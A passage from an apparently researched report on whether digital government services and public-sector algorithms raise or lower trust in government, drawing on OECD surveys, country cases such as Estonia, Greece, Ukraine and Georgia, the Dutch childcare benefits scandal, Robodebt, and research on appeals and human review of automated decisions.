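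As with the OECD's estimates for AI, holding related beliefs constant may understate the effect of services on trust. The associations for service satisfaction, fair treatment of claims and proper use of personal data add up to about 4.4 points for the national government in member countries, which is still less than the 6.0 for evidence-based decisions alone.

Changes over time show a similar pattern. In countries where trust in the national government moved by at least four points between 2023 and 2025, the OECD estimated that shifts in opinions about complex policy decisions could account for far more of the change than shifts in opinions about everyday dealings with the state.

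Contact with an office seems to increase trust a little. The OECD found that recent users of administrative services were 3 percentage points more likely than other people to trust the national government and 4 points more likely to trust the civil service. They were also 6 points more likely to think an official would refuse a bribe. In Japan and Korea the differences in trust exceeded 10 points, perhaps because people there expect worse service than they get. Croatia, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany and Norway showed no substantial difference.

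The OECD cautiously interprets these gaps as partly causal because people who need a passport cannot avoid the passport office. This interpretation is reasonable, but some people avoid offices because they distrust them, and users may differ from non-users in other ways. If an official's courtesy produces part of the gain, a service without the official may lose that part.

### How trust colours satisfaction

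Two people can judge the same portal differently because one already trusts the government and the other doesn't. When a page takes a minute to load, the first blames her connection, and the second sees another sign of government incompetence. The first reports more satisfaction and more trust, although the portal changed neither person's opinion of the government. Steven Van de Walle and Geert Bouckaert warned of this problem in *Public Service Performance and Trust in Government* (2003).

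The OECD says in *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis* that its results do not show that better opinions of services cause trust, and that the influence probably runs both ways. Political scientists face the same problem when they study how the economy affects trust. De Blok and Van Der Meer point out in *What You Get is What You Give* that researchers have struggled to show that satisfaction with a government's performance causes trust in it.

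Early findings on e-government were encouraging. Tolbert and Mossberger (2006), in *The effects of E-government on trust and confidence in government*, analysed a Pew survey of Americans and found that people who used a local government website were more likely to trust local government. Their two-stage model first estimates who uses e-government, then relates that estimate to trust. This removes reverse causation only if some factor affects trust solely through website use, which is hard to guarantee.

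Later studies were less encouraging. Morgeson, VanAmburg and Mithas (2011), in *Misplaced Trust*, studied 787 users of American federal services. E-government may have raised users' confidence in the agency's future performance, but it did not make them more satisfied with their dealings with the agency and was not linked to trust in the federal government as a whole.

In Singapore, a high-trust comparison case, Teo, Srivastava and Jiang (2008) surveyed 214 users of government websites and found that those who trusted the government more also trusted its websites more, while trust in technology showed no such link. The study treated trust in government as a cause of trust in the websites, the reverse of the hope that better digital services rebuild trust in government, but a single survey cannot prove either direction.

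Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, are better evidence. Three-wave panels in Germany and Norway found several cases in which people who became more satisfied with services also came to trust political institutions more. Fixed differences between people, such as a trusting temperament, cannot explain this link, but an event that changed both opinions could, such as an election won by the respondent's party.

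The best evidence that better services rebuild trust comes from experiments that didn't involve digital services. In *Trust in State and Nonstate Actors* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Ali Cheema and colleagues accurately told randomly chosen villagers in Punjab, Pakistan, that state courts had become faster. The villagers became more willing to use the courts and entrusted more money to the state in games with real stakes. They also trusted the informal village councils that compete with the courts less. News of one better service therefore increased trust in the state in a place where many people avoided it, at least during the study visit.

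*Cash Transfers Increase Trust in Local Government* (2019), by David Evans, Brian Holtemeyer and Katrina Kosec, examines a cash programme in randomly chosen Tanzanian villages. Trust rose in elected village leaders but not in appointed officials. The villagers received money, which is easier to notice than a faster form. Neither experiment shows that people came to trust ministers in the capital.

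### Estonia and Greece: good services, little gain

Estonia, a comparison case just above the low-trust threshold, has had one of the world's most complete digital states for two decades. It has issued electronic identity cards since 2002 and allowed online voting since 2005. ERR News' *OECD: User satisfaction with Estonia's public services among highest in EU* reports on an autumn 2024 survey of 1,520 users, which found that 82% were satisfied with the services they had used around events such as a birth or retirement. That was 10 points above the average of the ten EU countries surveyed. The survey also found that 72% preferred online channels.

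Yet Estonians' trust in their government is below the OECD average. The share with high or moderately high trust fell by 9 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, to 38%, although 83% of users were satisfied with administrative services in 2023 (OECD, 2024). In 2025, the share with high or moderately high trust was 37%. Eurobarometer's figure that year was 36%, according to Statistics Estonia's *Effective state and rule of law*.

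| Share with high or moderately high trust | Estonia 2023 | Estonia 2025 | Greece 2023 | Greece 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | 38% | 37% | 32% | 24% |
| Parliament | 27% | 31% | 32% | 25% |
| Local government | 46% | 45% | 39% | 28% |
| Civil service | 49% | 47% | 31% | 24% |
| Police | 74% | 70% | 51% | 44% |
| Courts | 62% | 61% | 47% | 39% |

Politics is the most likely reason for the low figures in Estonia. Prices rose very fast after Russia invaded Ukraine, and later governments raised taxes. In a 2026 poll, 63% of Estonians disapproved of Prime Minister Kristen Michal and 21% approved, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia: Two thirds disapprove of government* (2026). Trust might be lower still without the digital state, and Estonians trust the civil service, which runs much of it, more than they trust the government. But good digital services have not made Estonians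 optimistic about government AI. The OECD found that more than 40% were not confident that it would bring any of the six good outcomes in its survey.

Greece digitised much later and faster. It created a digital ministry in 2019 and opened a single portal, gov.gr, in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. By the government's count, which includes every small online step, digital transactions rose from 8.8 million in 2018 to about 1.2 billion in 2022. The state now issues new pensions much faster. The OECD reported that recent users' satisfaction with both the speed of services and the competence of staff rose by 4 points between 2023 and 2025, but their overall satisfaction stayed at 54%.

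Over the same two years, trust in the national government fell from 32% to 24%. By the end, 64% of Greeks had low or no trust in it, according to the Greek news site ot.gr. The OECD suggests that trust recovers slowly after a deep crisis and does not yet reflect the improvements. That delay can explain why trust has not risen, but not why it fell.

Recent events unrelated to the portal explain the drop better. In February 2023 a train crash at Tempi killed 57 people, and two years later huge crowds protested against what many saw as a cover-up. In 2025 European prosecutors were investigating fraud in Greek farm subsidies, and living costs remained high. The share of Greeks who thought the government used evidence in its decisions fell from 37% to 30%, and the OECD found this belief to be the one most closely linked to trust in government. Local government and the courts also lost trust, so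 the decline went beyond one party.

### Ukraine: a popular app in wartime

In February 2020 Ukraine launched Diia, an app that holds identity documents and gives access to state services. It had roughly 13 million users by the end of 2021 and more than 22 million in 2025. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainians used it to report damage and to claim payments after losing their homes or jobs. In September 2025 the government added an assistant, Diia.AI, whose first service was issuing income certificates in a chat.

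Trust in Ukraine's government did not grow steadily with use of the app, as it should have if the app were driving trust. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), a polling organisation, found that 14% of Ukrainians trusted the government in December 2021, nearly two years after the launch, 52% in December 2022 and 26% in December 2023. The number of users grew throughout. These figures fit much better with the common pattern of people rallying behind their leaders when a war begins and losing patience as it drags on.

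Trust in President Volodymyr Zelensky also followed political events. In KIIS polls it fell from 65% in June 2025 to 58% in early August, after parliament passed a law that curbed the independence of two anti-corruption bodies. Protests made the government reverse the law within days. Diia may still have softened the decline, because continuing to pay compensation under bombardment shows that the state can function. No comparable group of Ukrainians lived through the war without the app, so nobody can measure this. The KIIS figures from 2021 to 2023 predate the AI assistant, so they cannot show its effect.

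### Georgia: trust that rose with conduct

Georgia offers the strongest case that better digital services can rebuild trust, though digital technology was only part of its reforms. After the Rose Revolution of 2003, President Mikheil Saakashvili's government dismissed the entire traffic police, about 16,000 officers notorious for demanding bribes, and hired a smaller, better-paid force. From 2011 it opened Public Service Halls, which used shared databases and let people get passports and register property or companies in one place. The hall in Tbilisi served thousands of visitors a day.

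Accounts of Georgia's police reform usually put confidence in the old force at about 10%. By about 2011, more than 80% of Georgians viewed the police favourably in polls for the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy. The exact gain is uncertain because the two figures may come from different questions. But in 2010 only 3% of Georgians told Transparency International that they had paid a bribe in the past year. Drivers could notice that officers no longer demanded money, and the public knew who had dismissed the old force.

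Economic growth and the hopes raised by the revolution may also have contributed. Some people may have hesitated to criticise the police, because the same government had filled the prisons under a harsh policy on crime.

In September 2012, television stations broadcast videos of guards abusing prisoners. Two weeks later, Saakashvili's party lost the parliamentary election, though its service halls were popular. The next government, led by Georgian Dream, kept the halls, but trust in the police was lower in the following years than at its peak. In late 2024, police used force against crowds protesting the government's decision to suspend talks on joining the European Union.

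### Relying on a service without trusting the government

People may rely on a service because it is convenient or because they have no alternative. Trusting an institution means expecting it to behave well even when nobody can check. A Ukrainian may rely on the Diia app for compensation while expecting ministers to steal from defence contracts, and she may have good reason for both. She can trust the app to issue a certificate without trusting the government not to misuse her data.

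Moving services online does not always rebuild trust. The share of Greeks who thought that public agencies would use their data only for legitimate purposes fell from 45% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, even as more dealings with the state moved online and gave it more data.

People who rely on a government app without trusting the government still save a bus fare and perhaps a bribe. They may also be right not to trust the government more because the app works, since getting a passport quickly is little evidence that a public contract went to the best bidder.

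Officials should therefore not cite downloads as proof of public confidence. When a ministry closes its counters, more people will use its app even if they like neither the app nor the ministry. Officials would learn more from repeated surveys with separate questions about the service, the agency and the government, especially if the ministry introduced the service in randomly chosen districts first. If only trust in the agency rose, that would show that people had noticed the improvement and given the agency credit for it without changing their opinion of the government.

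## How citizens react when an official algorithm fails

A well-run digital service raises trust in the government a little at best, but a badly run one may lower it by more, partly because software makes mistakes differently from officials.

Suppose an office decides 10,000 benefit claims a year and gets 400 wrong. Mistakes that clerks make through haste or tiredness fall more or less at random, but one faulty rule in software may produce wrong decisions for all 400 seasonal workers who applied. The error rate is 4% either way, but a seasonal worker's chance of a wrong decision is 4% with the clerks and 100% with the software. Because her workmates have received the same letter, none of them will blame bad luck. Programmers could correct all 400 decisions at once, but until they do, every new seasonal worker who applies will also get a wrong decision.

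A claimant who meets a careless clerk can complain about him or hope to get a different clerk next time. When software makes the mistake, she can't hope for a different one, and there is often nobody in particular to blame. She can reasonably conclude from one mistake that the same system will make others, but it is less obvious that she should distrust unrelated systems.

### From one failed system to the next

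People seem to distrust other government algorithms after one fails. For *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in the United States, a low-trust state, to test whether people generalise more from a government algorithm's failure than from an official's.

In a typical study, 300 people matched to the US population read a news article about errors in Universal Credit, a British benefit. Half of them read that an algorithm had made the errors, and half that a person had. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm or a person working for the state of Arkansas was to miscalculate social security payments. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person. The gap persisted in another study where everyone first learned that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were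 inaccurate.

Longoni and colleagues attribute people's greater tendency to generalise from an algorithm's failure than from an official's to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than officials are. When they read that states used different contractors and that the states' algorithms had little in common, they no longer generalised more from algorithms than from people. Knowledge of AI did not prevent generalising, since technology workers did it too. People who were uneasy with new technology generalised more strongly.

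This belief can affect what people do. In another study, people who had read about an algorithm's mistakes said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits if their own state used one. The largest gap was in trust. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had failed at preventing child abuse for the police in one American county, then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police if they used the same kind of decision-maker. Trust averaged 2.52 for an algorithm and 4.02 for a person. However, every participant in that study read about a failure, so the gap may partly reflect an existing dislike of algorithms in child protection.

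In the United States, where agencies buy from many suppliers, a failure in Michigan is little evidence of a problem with the software in Ohio. Judging one system by another's failure is more reasonable where one body builds most of the state's systems, as AKSHI does in Albania. Citizens also have good reason to do so if they believe that the same people wrote the software or took a cut of the contract.

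Keeping the final decision with a person made a large difference. When participants read that the second state's algorithm would only assist that person, they expected no more errors than from a person alone. But they were responding to a description, and in practice a busy official may simply approve what the software proposes.

### Less outrage at a machine

People can be less angry at software than at an official. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked people to react to employers that discriminated by sex, age or race. Participants, who included employees of Norwegian technology firms, were less outraged when an algorithm, rather than a person, made the decisions.

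Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, even though a biased program can reject thousands of people and a prejudiced recruiter only dozens. People care about motives as well as numbers, and the participants were less inclined to think that an algorithm was prejudiced. Their outrage rose when the program came from male programmers at a company known for sexist practices. In the published version of the research, Bigman and his co-authors report that people were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated.

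Research on how people judge discrimination by algorithms is not settled. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. All of this work concerns discrimination, and the outrage experiments concern hiring, so the results may not apply to decisions about taxes or benefits.

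Even if the outrage finding holds, it is compatible with what Longoni and colleagues found, because the two groups of researchers asked about different things. Outrage is a judgement about who is to blame for a past act, whereas generalising is a prediction about what will go wrong next. A car owner whose brakes fail may feel less anger than if someone had cut the cable, yet be more worried about other cars of the same make.

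If citizens react to official software this way, they may stop using a faulty service without protesting much, which suits the officials who bought it. In a low-trust state, however, many people will not believe that a mistake was innocent. If they assume that a minister's friends designed the software, they can attribute a motive to it, as participants did with the sexist company, and feel as angry as they would at a person.

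### When people learn what could go wrong

Citizens can also lose confidence before anything has failed, simply by learning how a system could. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short scenarios, one each about tax returns, welfare applications and decisions on bail. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each scenario:

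- Officials or judges do the work, with the delays and inconsistencies that this brings.
- An AI system does much of it, faster, more cheaply or more consistently.
- The AI has the same benefits, but the state comes to depend on it. In the tax scenario, the agency has dismissed so many staff that nobody can find the cause of its errors.
- The AI has the same benefits, but people can hardly contest its decisions. Officials approve them unread, and another AI review comes before any human one.
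- The AI has the same benefits, but nobody can assess how it decides, because its maker keeps the criteria secret.

After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that citizens were losing control over its decisions. They also said whether the state should use more AI or less.

| Scenario | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
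|---|---|---|
| Officials | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI, with dependency | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI, hard to contest | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI, hard to assess | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Reading only about benefits raised trust by half a point but also made people feel they had less control. Reading about any of the three risks cancelled the gain and lowered trust to about half a point below trust in officials. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk then wanted the state to use less AI.

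The experiment probably overstates the effect an ordinary news report would have. Its passages on risk were long and strongly worded, and one described a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The scenario with officials mentioned delays and small mistakes but no comparable breakdown, such as a corrupt tax office that nobody can appeal against. A reader in a low-trust state may picture that kind of office as the alternative to an algorithm.

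Participants also did not clearly distinguish the three risks. In a pilot with 301 people, the passage on contesting decisions made participants doubt that they could challenge an unfair decision, as intended, but the other two passages raised the same doubt almost as much. The experiment therefore cannot show which risk a government should fix first.

### What benefit claimants will accept

Governments often defend automation as faster. Before an inquiry exposed Australia's Robodebt scheme, the responsible agency reported that it had processed 1.3 million claims for unemployment benefit in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, asked how many wrongful refusals people would accept in return for speed.

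Three studies included 3,249 people in total. The first used a representative sample of 987 Americans, a fifth of whom received welfare benefits. The second recruited 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them on Universal Credit, and the third surveyed 800 Americans. In the first two, participants compared a public servant with an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims, and rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

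On average, American participants would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals to get a decision one week sooner, and British participants about 5 points more. Claimants were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. These gaps are modest but appeared across the range of trade-offs. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as the public servant, British participants slightly preferred the public servant.

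When people who did not claim benefits were asked to answer as a claimant would, they overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 points in the British one, even though the British participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. Claimants in Britain predicted other people's answers almost correctly. A ministry that consults the general public will therefore tend to get a more favourable opinion of the AI than its own clients hold.

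The British participants also said whether replacing public servants with each AI program would raise or lower their trust in the government. The less they liked a program, the more trust they expected to lose, with a strong correlation among both claimants (0.77) and others (0.84). Their answers were more closely related to a program's accuracy than to its speed, so a government cannot assume that faster decisions will make up for wrong ones. Since the same people answered both questions in one sitting, some of the correlation may reflect a wish to be consistent.

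Dong and colleagues told some of the British participants that rejected claimants could ask a human to reconsider. These participants believed it, but their preferences differed only slightly, and not significantly, from those of people who had heard nothing about an appeal. According to the Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), the promise of an appeal slightly increased trust but did not change people's basic assessment.

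In one experiment, people were reassured by a human who makes the final decision, but in another they were not reassured by a human who hears appeals. One possible reason is that an appeal helps only after a refusal, when the claimant may already be behind with the rent and has to prove the state wrong. This is only a guess, because the two experiments measured different things in different countries. People may also have doubted that an appeal would be any use, since that depends on actual remedies, which a sentence in a survey can't provide.

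### Reading about AI and being judged by it

Most people will hear about a failed system without being its victim. A field experiment with American workers, begun in February 2023, compared secondhand and personal experience. Researchers hired people through an online labour market, and either an algorithm or a named member of staff decided who got the better-paid task. The task was to rate expert comments that were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable, or about fashion. Several days later, 1,502 of the workers answered a seemingly unrelated survey on whether governments should use algorithms in decisions about parole, food stamps, police patrols and similar matters.

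Being assigned to a task by an algorithm did not change these opinions, even among workers whom it had turned down for the better pay. Workers did notice the algorithm, since those it had assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort. The comments did change opinions. For example, workers who had read favourable ones were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while unfavourable comments lowered support by 8 points. Workers who had been sceptical also became more favourable after reading positive comments. Opinions on parole, where the workers had been most opposed to AI, barely changed.

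The result suggests that news coverage of a failure may affect public opinion more than personal experience of a bad decision. But the workers whom the algorithm turned down lost only a two-dollar bonus, which is very different from a family losing its benefits. The survey also measured support for AI, which is narrower than trust in the state.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Surveys in the Netherlands, a comparison case with higher trust, have covered both the victims of such a failure and the public. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked their entitlement later. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used foreign nationality as a risk factor and gave staff no reasons for its scores.

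The penalty ruined families. If a parent had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of her own contribution, the authority often reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. Many of the victims had low incomes or a migrant background. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The model was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag*, Van der Grient and Kay (2021) surveyed 1,085 parents who had come forward as possible victims. Of these, 35% said they had received their first demand for repayment before 2010, years before the authority had the model. A later inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, found that the house itself had pushed for harsh policies on fraud. The scandal is therefore clearer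 evidence of how people react to a cruel system that included an algorithm than of how they react to an algorithm alone.

Van der Grient and Kay found that 64% of the parents had little or no trust in the government in the autumn of 2021, and about a third had none. Only 12% still trusted it, and these were the parents the affair had hurt least. The parents said the authority had demanded an average of about €27,000 from them. Of those asked about their finances, 54% very much wanted a document to prove to creditors that they were not fraudsters. Some said they no longer dared to apply for benefits.

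The survey probably understates the damage, because the telephone interviewers worked for the government body that handles compensation, and parents with the largest debts seem to have been under-represented. No one measured the same parents' trust before the demands arrived. In July 2021, two members of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to measure victims' trust every quarter (Azarkan and Van Raan, 2021, *Motie van de leden Azarkan en Van Raan*).

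Among the general public, the measured effect on trust depends on what the survey asks. Kanne and Driessen (2021), in *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*, polled 1,448 Dutch adults in March 2021, weeks after the government resigned. The childcare benefits scandal had damaged trust in the government for 71% of respondents, by their own account, compared with 51% for the handling of earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen and 36% for the pandemic. Yet trust in members of parliament had risen from 43% in 2018 to 49%, and trust in ministers from 45% to 49%.

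People are poor judges of how an event has changed their own trust, and many who say it fell are only expressing disapproval. The pandemic may also have raised trust at the same time, hiding a loss. Trust in politics later fell, reaching a record low by 2023, but trust in the police, the health service and the legal system stayed close to 80% (DutchNews.nl, *The Dutch have less trust in politicians but more in each other*, 2023). Official figures show a new low for trust in politics in 2025, the year another cabinet collapsed (DutchNews.nl, *Trust in Dutch politicians and parliament falls to record low*). So many things went wrong in Dutch politics in those years that nobody can say how much of the decline is due to the scandal.

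### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, another comparison case from a higher-trust state, began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits, and the government automated it the following year. The software used no machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight.

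Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and then claims benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The software spreads her income evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that the state overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips that are several years old.

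Averaging income is accurate for someone with a steady wage but wrong for almost anyone with irregular work, who is also more likely to need benefits. Before automation, staff checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and afterwards the system sent as many as 20,000 letters a week. The judge who approved a court settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

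National surveys show no collapse in trust that coincided with the scheme. In the Australian Election Study, the share of voters who thought people in government could be trusted fell from 34% in 2013 to 26% in 2016, before the automated letters went out. It was 25% in 2019, when the scheme ended, and 30% in 2022. In the OECD's surveys, the share with high or moderately high trust in the national government rose from 38% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while the royal commission was exposing the scheme. A new government took office between the two OECD surveys, and voters may have blamed the old one.

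These are averages for the whole population, and about one adult in fifty received an unlawful demand. Even if all of them had stopped trusting the government, the national figure would have fallen by at most two percentage points. Witnesses and submissions to the commission describe what the scheme did to people, but they can't show how common distrust became among the victims, because the people who came forward were not a random sample.

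### Whether distrustful publics react more strongly

In a low-trust state, a failure could have a larger effect because it confirms what people suspected, or a smaller one because they had little trust to lose. Both can happen, as in this invented example. Two women are judging whether the benefits agency is careless. They agree that a careless agency has a 50% chance of causing a scandal within five years and a careful one a 10% chance. When a scandal breaks, each revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

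| | Chance that the agency is careless, before | After the scandal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting woman | 20% | 56% | +36 points |
| Distrustful woman | 80% | 95% | +15 points |

The trusting woman changes her mind about the agency more than twice as much as the distrustful woman does, so a survey would find a larger loss of trust in her country. But suppose that each woman stops claiming benefits once she is 90% sure that the agency is careless. The failure then makes only the distrustful woman stop. A failure in a low-trust state could therefore barely change poll results and still lead people to stop claiming help they are entitled to.

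There is some evidence that low trust can fall further. The United States is a low-trust state, and so was Britain in the OECD's 2023 survey, where about 27% of adults had high or moderately high trust in the government. Experiments in both countries still found lower trust among people who had read about an algorithm's failures or risks. There is also a hint in the British results that trust can only fall so far. In the tax and bail scenarios, describing the risks lowered trust by 0.4 to 0.7 points. In the welfare scenario, where trust in the version with officials was lowest, the falls were only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and two of the three could have been due to chance. But that version described waits of four to six weeks and frequent hardship, so the alternative to AI may have looked worse.

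The Dutch poll suggests the opposite. Nearly all supporters of Forum voor Democratie, a radical right party whose voters already had very little trust in the government, said the scandal had damaged that trust further. Only about half of the supporters of the prime minister's party, who trusted the government far more, said the same. Distrustful people may have lost more trust, or they may have used the question to express distrust they already had.

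*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Institutional Trust* (Prelle, 2025) describes an experiment in Italy that comes closer to settling the matter than these comparisons, none of which was designed to do so. Participants first state their trust in a welfare institution, then learn whether a human, an AI or a combination of the two made its decision. Prelle expects their reactions to depend on their existing views of institutions and their past dealings with them.

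Few Americans or Britons have had to bribe a clerk, so their reactions may not predict those of a Kenyan whose health insurance bill is too high because a model overestimated her income. She may remember that the old system failed her too, and think no worse of the new one. But if the government promised her that a machine would treat everyone fairly, the wrong bill breaks that promise, and she may be slower to believe the government's next promise.

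## Who can contest an automated decision

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, understand it and have it changed. Agencies rarely offer this unless someone outside can insist on it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. An ombudsman whom a ministry can ignore without consequences meets only part of this definition.

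### What a refused applicant needs

In South Africa, a low-trust state in most surveys, the Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $20) a month to working-age adults with almost no income. The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes how people applied online and software then searched government databases for signs of income and checked with the applicant's bank how much money had come in that month. If an unemployed woman receives R700 from her brother to buy their mother's medicine, the agency refuses her because the bank check counts every deposit as income and the income limit is R624.

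To contest an automated decision, a person has to know about it and be given reasons she can answer. Applicants usually hear the outcome, but people whom a risk score marks for inspection may never find out. The reason "income found" is too vague to answer, whereas "a deposit of R700 on 4 May" lets an applicant explain what the money was for. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check on a mobile phone customer. It held that the company had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. The ruling binds courts in Bulgaria, Romania and Greece.

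Someone then has to review her case. South Africa's rules let her appeal but barred her from submitting anything she had not included in her application, and the online form had no room for an explanation. Whoever heard the appeal would see the same R700. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at a later hearing, the groups challenging the rules said 99% of appeals failed and the database checks wrongly excluded people in 33% of cases. These figures come from one side, but almost every appeal will fail if reviewers see only the data that led to the refusal.

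Many people never appeal. A 11 Initiative, a Belgrade organisation that campaigns for economic and social rights, monitors Serbia's Social Card register. Its *Social Card continues to push poor people out* (2026) reports that more than 60,000 people lost assistance in the register's first four years and only 1,818 appeals followed.

The group's figure for the latest year, 2,756, is the net fall in recipients from 152,982 to 150,226, so it includes people who no longer qualified. One appeal may also cover a whole family. If the average case involved three people, about 9% of cases led to an appeal instead of 3%. Either share is low for people losing about €100 a month.

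When few people appeal and few appeals succeed, very few wrong decisions are corrected. In a country with Serbia's lower appeal rate and South Africa's success rate, 10,000 wrong refusals would lead to 300 appeals and 3 corrections. An information campaign that tripled the number of appeals would raise corrections to 9. Accepting new evidence might raise the success rate to 50%, and the same 300 appeals would then produce 150 corrections.

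### When an official reviews the computer's answer

Governments often promise that a person will check what the software proposes. In the British experiment on benefits, promising a human appeal barely changed people's opinion of an AI program, and research on reviewers gives some support for their caution.

Poland, where few people trusted the government, began in 2014 to use a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, reports that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Clerks had little time for each person, and some worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors.

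Automation bias is undue deference to a computer. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), using three experiments in the Netherlands, a comparison case with higher trust. Participants made a staffing decision about teachers after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human expert, and were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

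In the second experiment, with 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, and a state that has not confronted a similar one cannot count on the same alertness. An official who follows the algorithm's advice on strangers but overrules it for his own group brings back favouritism, while the score makes his decisions look neutral.

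Officials may also follow a score so that they can blame it later. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) cites evidence from bail hearings in the US state of Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. The researcher who produced that evidence suggested that judges expected the recommendation to take part of the blame if the defendant reoffended.

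Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public excuses officials in this way. They asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, participants blamed the judge slightly more when he had followed an algorithm (by 9% of the scale) and when he had rejected its advice to jail the man (by 6%). A further experiment found no significant difference between a judge who had an algorithm's advice and one who decided alone. The algorithm did not reduce the public's blame, but a clerk usually fears her manager more than the public, and a manager may well ask why she overruled the system.

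Human reviewers can catch a system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls about child neglect in an American county. A technical fault had made their software show wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overruling the software required a supervisor's approval. They could also read the call notes and the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt a score.

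A reviewer who sees only the score can add little. In Serbia, a social worker may receive an alert that a recipient's income has risen, and A 11 Initiative's *The continuing saga* says that social work centres often stop the payment before checking the facts. If the alert is wrong, the recipient goes without the payment in the meantime.

In a corrupt office, officials can also sell their power to overrule the computer. Taking that power away would leave the woman with the R700 deposit without help. An agency can instead record every override with a reason and have somebody from another office re-examine a random sample.

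### Making an agency explain its model

Reporters had to fight for documents before they could rebuild Kenya's health insurance model. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the Social Health Authority for the model's exact formula, variables and weights. According to Lighthouse Reports, the authority would not acknowledge the request, although Kenyan law gives public bodies 21 days to answer one. The reporters complained to the ombudsman, who ordered the authority to respond. In November 2025 the authority named the survey behind the model and disclosed the formula and the 43 variables, but not the weights.

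The ombudsman could force the authority to answer but let it choose how complete the answer would be. The model's weights were missing, so a family can learn that electricity counts toward its bill but not whether it adds KSh 5 or KSh 144. In a model that predicts the logarithm of consumption, a weight of 0.25 on electricity (an invented figure) would multiply the estimate by about 1.28. A household paying KSh 650 would then owe about KSh 506 without electricity, a difference of KSh 144.

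Even if the family knew the model's weights, it could correct only wrong entries in its record. If it does have electricity, that entry is correct even though the authority's income estimate is wrong. To show that the model errs systematically, someone has to test it on many households. The reporters could do this because the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics makes its survey data available and gave them some variables missing from its catalogue.

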